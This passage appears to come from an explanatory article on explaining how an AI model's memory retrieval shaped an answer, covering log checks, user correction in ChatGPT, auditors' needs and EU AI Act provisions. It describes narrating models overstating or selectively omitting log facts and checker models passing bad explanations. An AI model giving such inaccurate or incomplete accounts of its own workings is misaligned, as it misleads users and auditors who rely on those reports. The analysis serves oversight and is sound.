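| Your allergy note ranked fourth, so the search did not deliver it | Compare with the rank and the cut-off | Correct |
| It ranked too low because the system had not retrieved it for 30 days | Recalculate the score with a recent retrieval | Correct but incomplete |
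| With the allergy note, the menu would have avoided nuts | Run the model again with the note added | Untested |

An ordinary program can check the claims about the query, the delivered notes and the rank if the narrating model names the relevant field for each. The safest method is to have software insert the values into fixed sentences, as it inserts quotations in *Deterministic Quoting*. The resulting prose is stiff, but the model cannot change a number.

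The word "because" needs more care, since the log may confirm that the note was old and ranked fourth without establishing that age was the reason. A closer match to the request would also have got this note into the context, so the explanation should mention both the note's age and how closely it matched. What the menu would have been can't be calculated from the log alone, so the system should run the test or leave that claim out.

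A second model could check freer prose, but the checking models that Liu and Zhao tested accepted most of the bad notes. Zhang and colleagues also found that models often write claims that go beyond their own quotations. A narrator could go beyond the log fields in the same way, for example by turning "ranked fourth" into "the assistant considered your allergy less important".

A description can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence matches a field. If the narrator mentions only the two notes that the model received, Ana won't find out that the allergy note missed the cut-off. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring every description to include certain fields, such as near misses and any component that the log does not cover.

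### What different readers need

If Ana discovers that the assistant has stored her sister's allergy as hers, she needs to see the note's wording and source rather than its similarity score, and she needs a way to correct it.

ChatGPT now offers some of this through a list of memory sources, which OpenAI introduced on all consumer plans on 5 May 2026, according to UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026). The list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails, according to OpenAI's *Memory FAQ*. OpenAI does not promise that the list is complete, although UD tells readers they can see exactly which of these sources shaped an answer.

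Users can type a correction to what ChatGPT remembers, but removing a memory is more complicated. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often without deleting its source. "Delete and turn off memory" deletes the information shown in the memory summary, but not the past chats. If the mistake about Ana's allergy came from an old chat, she may need to delete that chat as well, and an explanation that names the original source would help her find it.

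People can check a statement faster when its citations are short extracts rather than whole documents. In the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, people took an average of 22 seconds with extracts and 47 seconds with whole documents to check whether a summary's citations fully supported it. For answers to questions, they took 35 seconds with extracts and 59 with whole documents. These times don't measure how well people understand why the system wrote an answer.

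To repair the June search, an engineer needs almost all the details that Ana can ignore, including the score components, the cut-off and the retriever version. The engineer also has to be able to change one of these and run the search again. A removal test is useful only after the log shows that the note reached the model. If the note didn't reach the model, the fault lies in storage or retrieval, and testing how the model uses its context would be a waste of time.

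A company may have chosen what to show an auditor, so the auditor needs evidence that nobody has altered the log, a list of the components it covers, and the freedom to choose which runs to repeat. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.5 Instant shows you what it remembered* warns that an incomplete list of memory sources could conflict with a company's own logs. If Ana's screen lists two notes and the log lists five, the auditor needs to know what rule removed the other three.

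A person affected by a decision may never have used the system. Suppose a bank's AI system retrieves documents from a loan applicant's file and recommends rejection. The applicant needs to know which facts counted against her, whether they are correct, and what might change the result. A list of the retrieved documents could help her find a mistake, such as another person's unpaid debt, but only testing the mistake's influence can show whether it affected the recommendation.

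The EU's AI Act deals with logs and explanations separately. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs, mainly to help companies and authorities identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of the decision. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, when a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system has to provide the explanation but does not have to base it on the logs, so a bank could send an applicant a clear explanation that nobody has compared with them. Both provisions were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed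 postponing the logging duty for Annex III systems to December 2027 at the latest, but not the right to an explanation.
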